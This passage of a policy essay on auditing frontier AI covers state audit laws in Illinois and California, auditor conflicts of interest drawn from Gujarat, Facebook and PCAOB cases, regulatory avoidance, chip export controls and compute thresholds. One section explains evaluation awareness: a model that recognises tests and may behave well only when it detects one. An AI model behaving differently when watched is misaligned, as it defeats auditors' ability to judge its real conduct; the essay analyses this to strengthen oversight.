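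Other findings last longer. Who can stop a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff feel able to object usually change slowly, so a yearly or half-yearly check may be enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine governance in depth once or twice a year, carry out a review after each new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the parts that change daily.

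With continuous monitoring, an audit certificate would reflect changes to a system instead of recording its state at one moment. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the filters and the tools attached. Software would compare these with the live system, and the certificate would lapse or drop a grade when one of them changed significantly. The public would at least know when a finding had expired. But the software would show only that something had changed, and someone would still have to work out whether the change mattered.

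People would also have to agree on which changes are significant, and they have not yet done so. Illinois leaves a similar decision to the companies, whose frameworks must explain how they determine when they have modified a model enough to require a new public report. More years of experience should help, since auditors could look back at which small changes turned out to matter. That record would be less useful if companies kept changing how they build their systems.

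### What the laws require, and when

The yearly audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Act, the auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties on safety frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. These requirements are narrower than Mondaq's description of the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. The Illinois audit is therefore closer to an audit of a management system, but it uses a framework the company wrote instead of the international standard.

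The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and make no copies. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the auditor's findings. But the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit, and the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. The first reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

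The Act does not set an assurance level either. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but in January 2026 no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI were detailed enough to use. An auditor could probably satisfy the Act with something close to level 1. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

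California has so far concentrated on the auditors. Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition therefore seems to exclude tests that no state law requires, including much of what model evaluators do today. According to Mondaq, registered auditors must describe the limitations of each audit in their report and keep their records for at least ten years.

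The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, which the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. Developers do not have to hire one, but they have some reason to, because if someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in the wording reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give such an audit.

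California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, moved the deadline for the criteria forward by eight months and the deadline for the registry by 13. It did not change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors.

| Date | What is due | Original deadline, if moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois Act takes effect | |
| 1 May 2027 | California publishes its criteria for Independent Verification Organizations | 1 January 2028 |
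| 1 December 2027 | California sets up its auditor registry | 1 January 2029 |
| 1 January 2028 | Framework duty and yearly audits begin in Illinois | |
| 1 January 2029 | California bans covered audits by unregistered auditors | |

California may soon go further. The order also asked officials whether the state should station verification organisations inside developers' labs. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the officials' recommendations, published on 16 November, would require licensed auditors to carry out ongoing assessments, with enough access to the models, and to give state regulators their unredacted findings. Such auditors could get much closer to level 3 than an annual auditor in Illinois. The recommendations are not law, but Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor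 Gavin Newsom has draft legislation ready and wants it passed before he leaves office.

### Whether models become harder to audit

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it, weakens reassuring audit results much more than alarming ones. A model that writes working attack code in a test can write attack code, whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model behaves well throughout a test it recognised, auditors learn less about how it will behave in ordinary use. This makes audits less useful to companies, which mostly want them for reassurance.

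Suppose a developer tests two models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and counts how often each uses files from outside it. The older model does so in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 3%. The newer model may be much better behaved in general, but if it also detects tests more often, it may be behaving better only when it detects one. An auditor could confirm the 3% as a test result without being able to say what the rate would be when customers use the model.

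If, in 96% of scenarios, the newer model considered that it might be in a test, an auditor would have few cases left to compare when checking whether this affected its behaviour. In a test with 500 scenarios, the model would fail to raise the possibility in only about 20. If it had a 3% chance of misbehaving in each of those, the auditor would see no misbehaviour in them more than half the time.

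*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken as AI systems change. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. The last two give auditors logs of what a model did for real customers, evidence that doesn't depend on how realistic a test is. But these logs are available only after release, which is too late to prevent the worst harms.

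Evaluation awareness also has little effect on the parts of an audit that deal with people and machines, such as checking who has access to a model's weights, who approved its release, and whether the company ran the tests it reported. If models become more aware of tests, auditors may have to rely more on such evidence, which is another argument for auditing whole companies.

AI tools should make that work easier. A level 2 audit involves reading thousands of pages of logs and decision records and rerunning the company's tests, and AI models can already do much of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest automating audit procedures wherever possible, and say an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see directly. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.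 But the same Act lets a company forbid auditors to copy anything, which may prevent them from running their own tools on the company's documents.

Lower costs alone would probably not change much. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit rule 0.2% of its annual revenue, so most of these companies could afford level 2 now. Brundage and colleagues also expect that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings. Automation would help more by making checks frequent enough to keep up with changes to the product. Someone would also have to check the auditing software, especially if it ran on a model made by the company being audited.

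Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, could help more directly with evaluation awareness. If auditors could see that a model had recognised a test, and whether this changed its answer, they would know which results to discount. At level 2, auditors would already use access to a model's internals to look for behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and level 3 would include extensive interpretability work on every model. At level 1, auditors can read only the model's answers and its written reasoning, so better interpretability methods will not help them until developers give them deeper access.

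## Why auditors miss or hide violations, and what changes that

An auditor with full access and good tools can still understate violations. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors working under this arrangement were still filing false reports 13 years after a court set it up. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports fell by about 80% within two years. Experience makes auditors better at spotting problems, but it does much less to remove their reasons for not reporting them.

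### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, which makes the client worth $1.5 million. This year the auditor finds a serious violation. If it reports the violation, there is a 50% chance that the developer will switch auditors, an expected loss of $750,000. If it omits the violation, there is a 2% chance that the omission will be exposed and cost it $5 million in business, an expected loss of $100,000. Omitting the violation has the lower expected loss unless the chance of exposure reaches 15%.

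The figures are invented, but reputation can be an even weaker check on auditors than they suggest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that an auditor may profit from being known as lenient, because many clients want a lenient auditor. They expect reputation to work better when a few large firms dominate auditing, though they think recent US history shows that even this is not enough without oversight. Very few companies train frontier AI models, so an AI auditor that loses one client may also lose a large part of its income.

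Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review of many studies of outside auditors. Auditors tend to be more lenient when they have known the client for a long time, can sell it other services, face more competition, take payment directly from it, or have less training. Training should improve as a profession matures. But a growing audit industry will probably have more competitors, more services to sell and longer relationships with its clients, so some pressures towards leniency could increase with time.

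### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The written rules were otherwise strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

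In 2009 Duflo and colleagues, working with the state's pollution regulator, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
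- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks found 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

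Under the new system, auditors falsely reported only about 5% of readings as within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result. The difference in reports was visible from the first season, so the auditors didn't need years to adjust.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

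The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is the reverse of what happened with Ontario's surgical checklists. The likely reason is how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

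The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without reporting more honestly if nobody rechecked their work, and rechecks would do little while plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more business. In the invented example above, a 20% chance of a recheck would make honest reporting more profitable, but only if a bad recheck cost the auditor $5 million.

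The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They followed it for only two years and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the study. That was 19 years after the first scheme. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes.

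The rest of India is moving more slowly. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. The rules also still mention audits that a project's owner assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that almost half the posts in the state pollution boards are vacant, so few officials may be available to act on an honest report.

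### Experience helps, familiarity doesn't

Clothing and electronics brands often hire outside auditors to look for child labour, unpaid wages or blocked fire exits at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, covers 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare how different teams judged the same place.

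In a 2021 summary of the work, Hugill, Short and Toffel report that audit teams found fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when they had been to the factory before, when all their members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand. Detection therefore improves with an auditor's years in the job but weakens with years at the same client.

Experienced auditors learn tricks such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour even when no children are there on the day. But the benefit shrinks over time, and the estimates imply that for teams with nobody much over 30, the number of violations cited would stop rising after about ten years of service. One reason, Short and colleagues suggest, is that confident inspectors feel freer to overlook violations they consider minor. If the inspectors are right about which ones are minor, a lower count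 is no loss, so these figures measure strictness better than accuracy.

Rotation would let auditors keep their experience while ending relationships that have become too close. But Gujarat already had a form of rotation before the experiment, and the reports were still false. Rotation may also slow audits down in AI, because a new team would need months to learn how a developer works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year at a time.

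### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook is a closer comparison to frontier AI developers than a textile mill is, because it is also a technology company with complex, secret systems. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the world's four largest accounting firms.

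The firm's third assessment covered the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users through a personality quiz app. The assessors mostly tested controls that Facebook had chosen and described, and their brief was no wider than in the first two assessments.

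In 2019 the Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the terms of its 2012 order. Assessors now have to gather and test their own evidence instead of relying mainly on what management tells them. The Commission can remove an assessor, but Facebook still pays them. Audits in Illinois will share some of the weakness of the 2012 order because frontier developers there write their own safety frameworks.

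### Inspecting the auditors

In American financial auditing, companies still pay their own auditors, but a separate board inspects the auditors' work. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine them. Its inspectors review the working papers from a sample of finished audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

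Inspections seem to have helped fairly quickly. They began in 2003 and reached audit firms at different times, so researchers can compare firms with and without inspection over the same period. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to inspection, a sign that they trusted the figures more. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of which worked in countries that blocked the board's inspectors. Those the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

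The improvement has not continued steadily since. The board's staff reported that in 29% of the audits they reviewed in 2020, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and was 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, and may have become stricter, so these are not failure rates for the whole profession. Still, they are high for a system that had been running for two decades, in a field whose standards are much older and more settled than AI's.

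Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's early record is a good reason to set one up at the start. It would need staff who could tell a careful model evaluation from a careless one, and auditing companies and developers would compete for the same people.

### Public or private auditors

Governments could avoid the conflict of interest over repeat business by doing the audits themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* to see when governments do this. Eight were American and covered areas such as aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

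*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), in a version with appendices, scores each industry from 1 to 3 on features such as potential harm to outsiders, how well people understand the risks and how sensitive the information is. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43, while accounting and telecoms equipment tied for lowest at 1.43. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with higher scores. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. Some of the measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern.

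From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive a test with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the auditor must see very sensitive information, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided they don't need sensitive information.
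3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For AI, the study concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private firms could check governance, security and simple benchmark results under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public auditors. The study does not measure whether public audits are more accurate. It describes who audits each industry and assumes that audits work better when the type of auditor suits the conditions.

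The usual argument for private auditors is that they have the expertise and can move faster than governments. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the skills, capacity and agility. Pay is part of the reason governments have trouble hiring specialists, since deep-learning engineers had the highest salaries of any specialists in Stein and colleagues' comparison. But governments have built technical staffs before. More than 70% of the people on the US Food and Drug Administration's audit teams are technical specialists.

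Public inspectors can grow lenient too. Short and colleagues cite research in which long relationships between government inspectors and the firms they inspected led to milder penalties. An understaffed agency may not inspect at all. In Gujarat, the auditors were still private firms but no longer depended on the plants for their fees and their next job, which suggests a way to combine public oversight with private auditing. A government that copied this would need far fewer experts than one that did every audit itself, though it would need some to do the rechecks.

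Stein and colleagues also found that in several industries, including aviation and medical software, public bodies used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. US states are starting with private auditors instead. If regulators see only what the developer publishes, they may still know little about how to judge an audit after ten years. California's November 2026 recommendations would help by giving regulators the unredacted findings.

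### Which safeguards the AI laws contain

In Illinois and California, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before 2009. California bans auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still want to be hired again. Its registered auditors must keep records that would let someone recheck their work, if the state assigned and funded the job.

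Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and that people moving between developers and auditors wait before starting their new jobs. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Only this last proposal would deal directly with the problem in the numerical example.

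Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat package by collecting a fixed fee from each large developer and assigning it an approved auditor for two or three years. With so few auditors and developers, the assignment would not be very random, but the developer would have no say in it. Rechecks would be harder than in a factory. A boiler usually burns the same fuel two weeks later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Access logs, release decisions and other records would be much easier to recheck.

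More years would give AI auditors more skill, which the factory audits suggest is worth having. But the largest gain in accuracy in any of these studies came from changing the auditors' incentives, and it began in the first season. Illinois still has just over a year before its audit duty starts. If it lets developers choose and pay their auditors, that bad arrangement could last for years, as it did for the first 13 years in Gujarat.

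## Closing loopholes and updating rules as AI changes

A rule for AI can stop working because companies find ways around it, or because the technology changes and the rule no longer covers the danger. Extra years give regulators more chances to revise their rules, but also give companies more time to find workarounds and AI more time to change. The clearest record so far comes from the US limits on chip exports to China, where officials have not become faster at closing gaps. More time would help mainly if governments used it to set up ways of updating rules in months instead of years.

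### Adaptation and drift

Suppose a law requires safety tests for any AI service with more than a million daily users. A company with 2.7 million could avoid the tests by splitting its service into three brands of 900,000 users each. This is adaptation, because the company changed what it did in response to the rule. Rules can also fail through drift, even when every company means to comply. For example, people might start running equally capable models on their own computers, where nobody counts the users, so the law would miss the risk from those models.

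*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples of how audit standards can fall out of date. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT used several copies of a text-only model together to carry out projects with many steps. People had assumed such models couldn't do this, and no developer's audit had tested for it. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. One that is no help to a bioterrorist today might be useful once the software for designing biological agents improves. The paper concludes that a standard written now is unlikely to be sufficient a year later.

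Companies are especially likely to adapt to numerical limits. Manheim and colleagues cite "Shorrock's Law of Limits", the observation that a limit tends to become a target. If reducing a model's bias score costs money, a company has a reason to stop once the score is just inside the limit.

Regulators can deal with drift by finding out what has changed. Adaptation is harder, because the company will respond to the fix as well.

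### Regulation, avoidance and re-regulation

The economist Edward Kane spent decades studying how banks respond to regulation. In *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm* (1991), he called firms' efforts to reduce the burden of a rule "avoidance", and the changes regulators make when they notice "reregulation". Firms then look for ways around the new rule, and the cycle starts again. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012), he distinguished avoidance from evasion. An avoider follows the words of a rule while defeating at least part of its purpose, whereas an evader breaks the rule.

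His main example was the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The accords gave each type of asset a risk weight, and riskier assets required more capital. Banks got rating agencies to rate packages of loans as safer than they were. They also sold some of their safest assets, which let them appear better capitalised without becoming safer. Most banks still reported far more capital than the rules required during the 2008 financial crisis, and the figures did not help predict which banks would need rescuing.

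In this cycle, firms avoid rules faster than regulators update them. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, a set of conference slides (Kane, 2011), describes avoidance as immediate and re-regulation as following "after a long delay", often because of a crisis. Kane's explanation was that a company's managers can lose their jobs in a takeover if they adapt slowly, while officials feel similar pressure mainly in crises and around elections. *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981) proposed that the gap widens when technology and markets change quickly and unpredictably, because firms respond sooner and regulators later, until innovation can overwhelm the rules.

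Kane thought the cycle had no stable end point. Whether it at least becomes less harmful depends on how much business each new workaround preserves, and on how quickly companies find workarounds and regulators close them. Suppose that each time regulators close a loophole, the next-best one preserves only 60% as much of the unwanted business. After three rounds 22% of the business is left, and after six rounds about 5%. But if new technology keeps supplying workarounds as good as the last, the business doesn't shrink. And if companies need one month to find a workaround and regulators need two years to close it, the business carries on 96% of the time.

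The cycle can also get worse over time. According to Kane's slides, avoidance became cheaper in the years before 2008, partly because the loopholes had become better defined. Regulators are also reluctant to remove a workaround that many people use. One network spread each depositor's money across its members, so that a single depositor could get up to $50 million of US government deposit insurance, far above the legal limit per bank. By 2012 more than 3,000 institutions had joined. A loophole may therefore become much harder to close while a regulator waits to see whether it matters.

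Kane was a fierce critic of banks and bank regulators, and these papers rely more on argument than on measurement to show that the cycle exists. AI developers also lack equivalents of the government guarantees that made avoidance so profitable for banks. But the other conditions Kane described apply to them, since their technology changes quickly and they know much more about it than regulators do.

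### How quickly a rule loses fit

In the four-factor formula, fit is the share of the risk that a rule addresses. Suppose a rule would fit perfectly on the day its drafters start work and loses fit at a constant rate r from then on. Writing it takes d years, so it has already lost some fit when it takes effect. It then stays in force for T years, until a replacement written in the same way takes over. Its average fit while in force is:

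average fit = e^(-rd) × (1 − e^(-rT)) / (rT)

The first factor is the fit that remains after drafting, and the second accounts for the average further loss while the rule is in force. If fit halves every two years, r is about 0.35. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Fit halves every | Time to write (d) | Replaced every (T) | Average fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 17% |
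| 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 5 years | 40% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1 year | 71% |
| 6 years | 3 years | 5 years | 54% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 3% |

If a committee takes three years to write its rules, a little less than Europe's first harmonised AI standard took, and replaces them every five years, their average fit is 17%. If it writes them in six months and revises them every year, the average fit is 71%. In this example, writing faster helps more than replacing rules more often. Replacing them yearly at the slower pace would also mean working on three drafts at once.

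The formula doesn't include the date, so a slow committee gets 17% in both 2027 and 2045 if AI keeps changing at the same speed. Waiting helps only if the committee gets faster or AI changes more slowly, as in the fifth row. If AI research speeds up, as in the last row, the same committee does much worse.

These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that later rules are no better than the first. In reality, drafters learn. Suppose the first rule addresses only 60% of the risk on the day drafting starts, and practice eventually raises this to 90%. The slow committee's average would rise from 10% to 15%, but this kind of learning could never take it past 17%. Drafters could gain more by learning which kinds of wording last, because that would reduce r. But companies also learn, and better avoidance would increase r.

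The model also assumes that drafters ignore whatever happens while they are writing, that a new rule takes effect as soon as the old one ends, and that a rule's fit declines smoothly. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a single new product can make a rule ineffective within weeks.

### Chip export controls

AI developers train their most capable models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

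The first workaround appeared about a month after the rule. The rule limited, among other things, how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia's A100 did so at 600 gigabytes per second. On 8 November, Euronews (2022) reported that Nvidia was already producing a version for China, the A800, which ran at 400. A company spokesperson said that the new chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

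BIS revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and set new limits on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance density (roughly, performance relative to size). It also created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to report to BIS before selling.

In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a chip with less processing power but a lot of fast memory. Its total processing performance was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the gray zone began for chips of its density. The H20 was also an example of drift, because the rule mainly measured processing, which matters most for training models. Fast memory matters more for running them, and developers were using a growing share of their computing power for that. BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then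 approved sales again in August after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the proceeds.

Chinese companies didn't need to import chips if they could use them in other countries. The 2023 revision restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the revision didn't clearly cover a Chinese company that rented computing time in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip sales worldwide and limited this kind of renting. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

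That announcement opened another gap. Some exporters apparently took it to mean that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy chips without a licence, and Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether those subsidiaries had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips this way. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales had needed a licence since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

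Other buyers broke the rules outright. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate. The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with helping to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

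In November 2026 BIS finally addressed renting directly. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold equals about 758 H100 chips, according to National Law Review. Exporters must identify the data centre's customers and their owners, and BIS will treat a data centre's refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to make smuggling through those countries harder.

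| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned to fit the 2022 limits | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| The H20 | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened in August | 17 months |
| Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Renting chips in other countries | October 2023 at the latest | November 2026 | At least 37 months |
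| Licence-free sales to countries that smugglers used | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

The first redesigned chips are still the fastest case, though later gaps should have closed sooner if officials were getting better at this. This is partly because the later problems were harder. BIS could deal with the A800 by changing a technical measure, but renting is a service, and the bureau wasn't sure it had the power to regulate services. Politics probably mattered more. The Diffusion Rule would have limited renting about 19 months after the 2023 revision, but a new administration dropped it after officials had written it.

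The government also reopened gaps on purpose. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of companies already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year (BIS, 2025). In return China suspended its own export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for the H200, a chip well above the old limits, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

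Far fewer H200s have probably arrived in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

The rules may have another gap. The new rule on renting does not cover data centres inside the United States, and the licence requirement for the five countries exempts buyers with a US headquarters. Ten days after BIS posted the rule, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

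### Compute thresholds and internal use

AI laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶, as did the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting trained models. Running at about 40% of their rated speed, 30,000 H100 chips would take around three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the 758 H100s in the new export rule would take about a year to perform 10²⁵.

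Legislators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. But the figure is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it becomes less accurate with time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁶. The new model could be just as dangerous, but the state laws would not cover it unless its developer had also trained one above the threshold.

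A fixed threshold works reasonably well if the main danger comes from whichever models are most capable at the time, because the leading developers keep using more computing power and stay above it. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold becomes less suitable every year. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which doesn't add to the computing power counted for training.

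Thresholds can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI identified GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025 it had counted more than 30. A regulator with a fixed staff has to divide its attention among all of them, including some far behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but exempt more of the efficient models.

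Another gap is that many duties begin only when a developer releases a model, so they don't cover models used only inside the company. California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model is one such duty. But a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it, or if it helps to design its successors and introduces flaws that nobody notices. Developers can also delay these duties by keeping a model internal for longer.

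California's law partly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from such use in their safety frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. The EU's AI Act is less clear. Its main duties apply to models that a company places on the market. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses, but also suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. This gap will matter more as developers do more of their research with unreleased models.

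### Laboratory tests and road emissions

Car emissions tests show the same problems developing over a longer period, in an industry whose products change much more slowly. Until 2017 the EU tested new cars only in a laboratory, on a 20-minute driving cycle that every manufacturer knew in advance. Manufacturers could legally prepare a car for the test, for instance by pumping up its tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. The test stayed almost the same over those 14 years, and manufacturers mostly learned how to do well in it.

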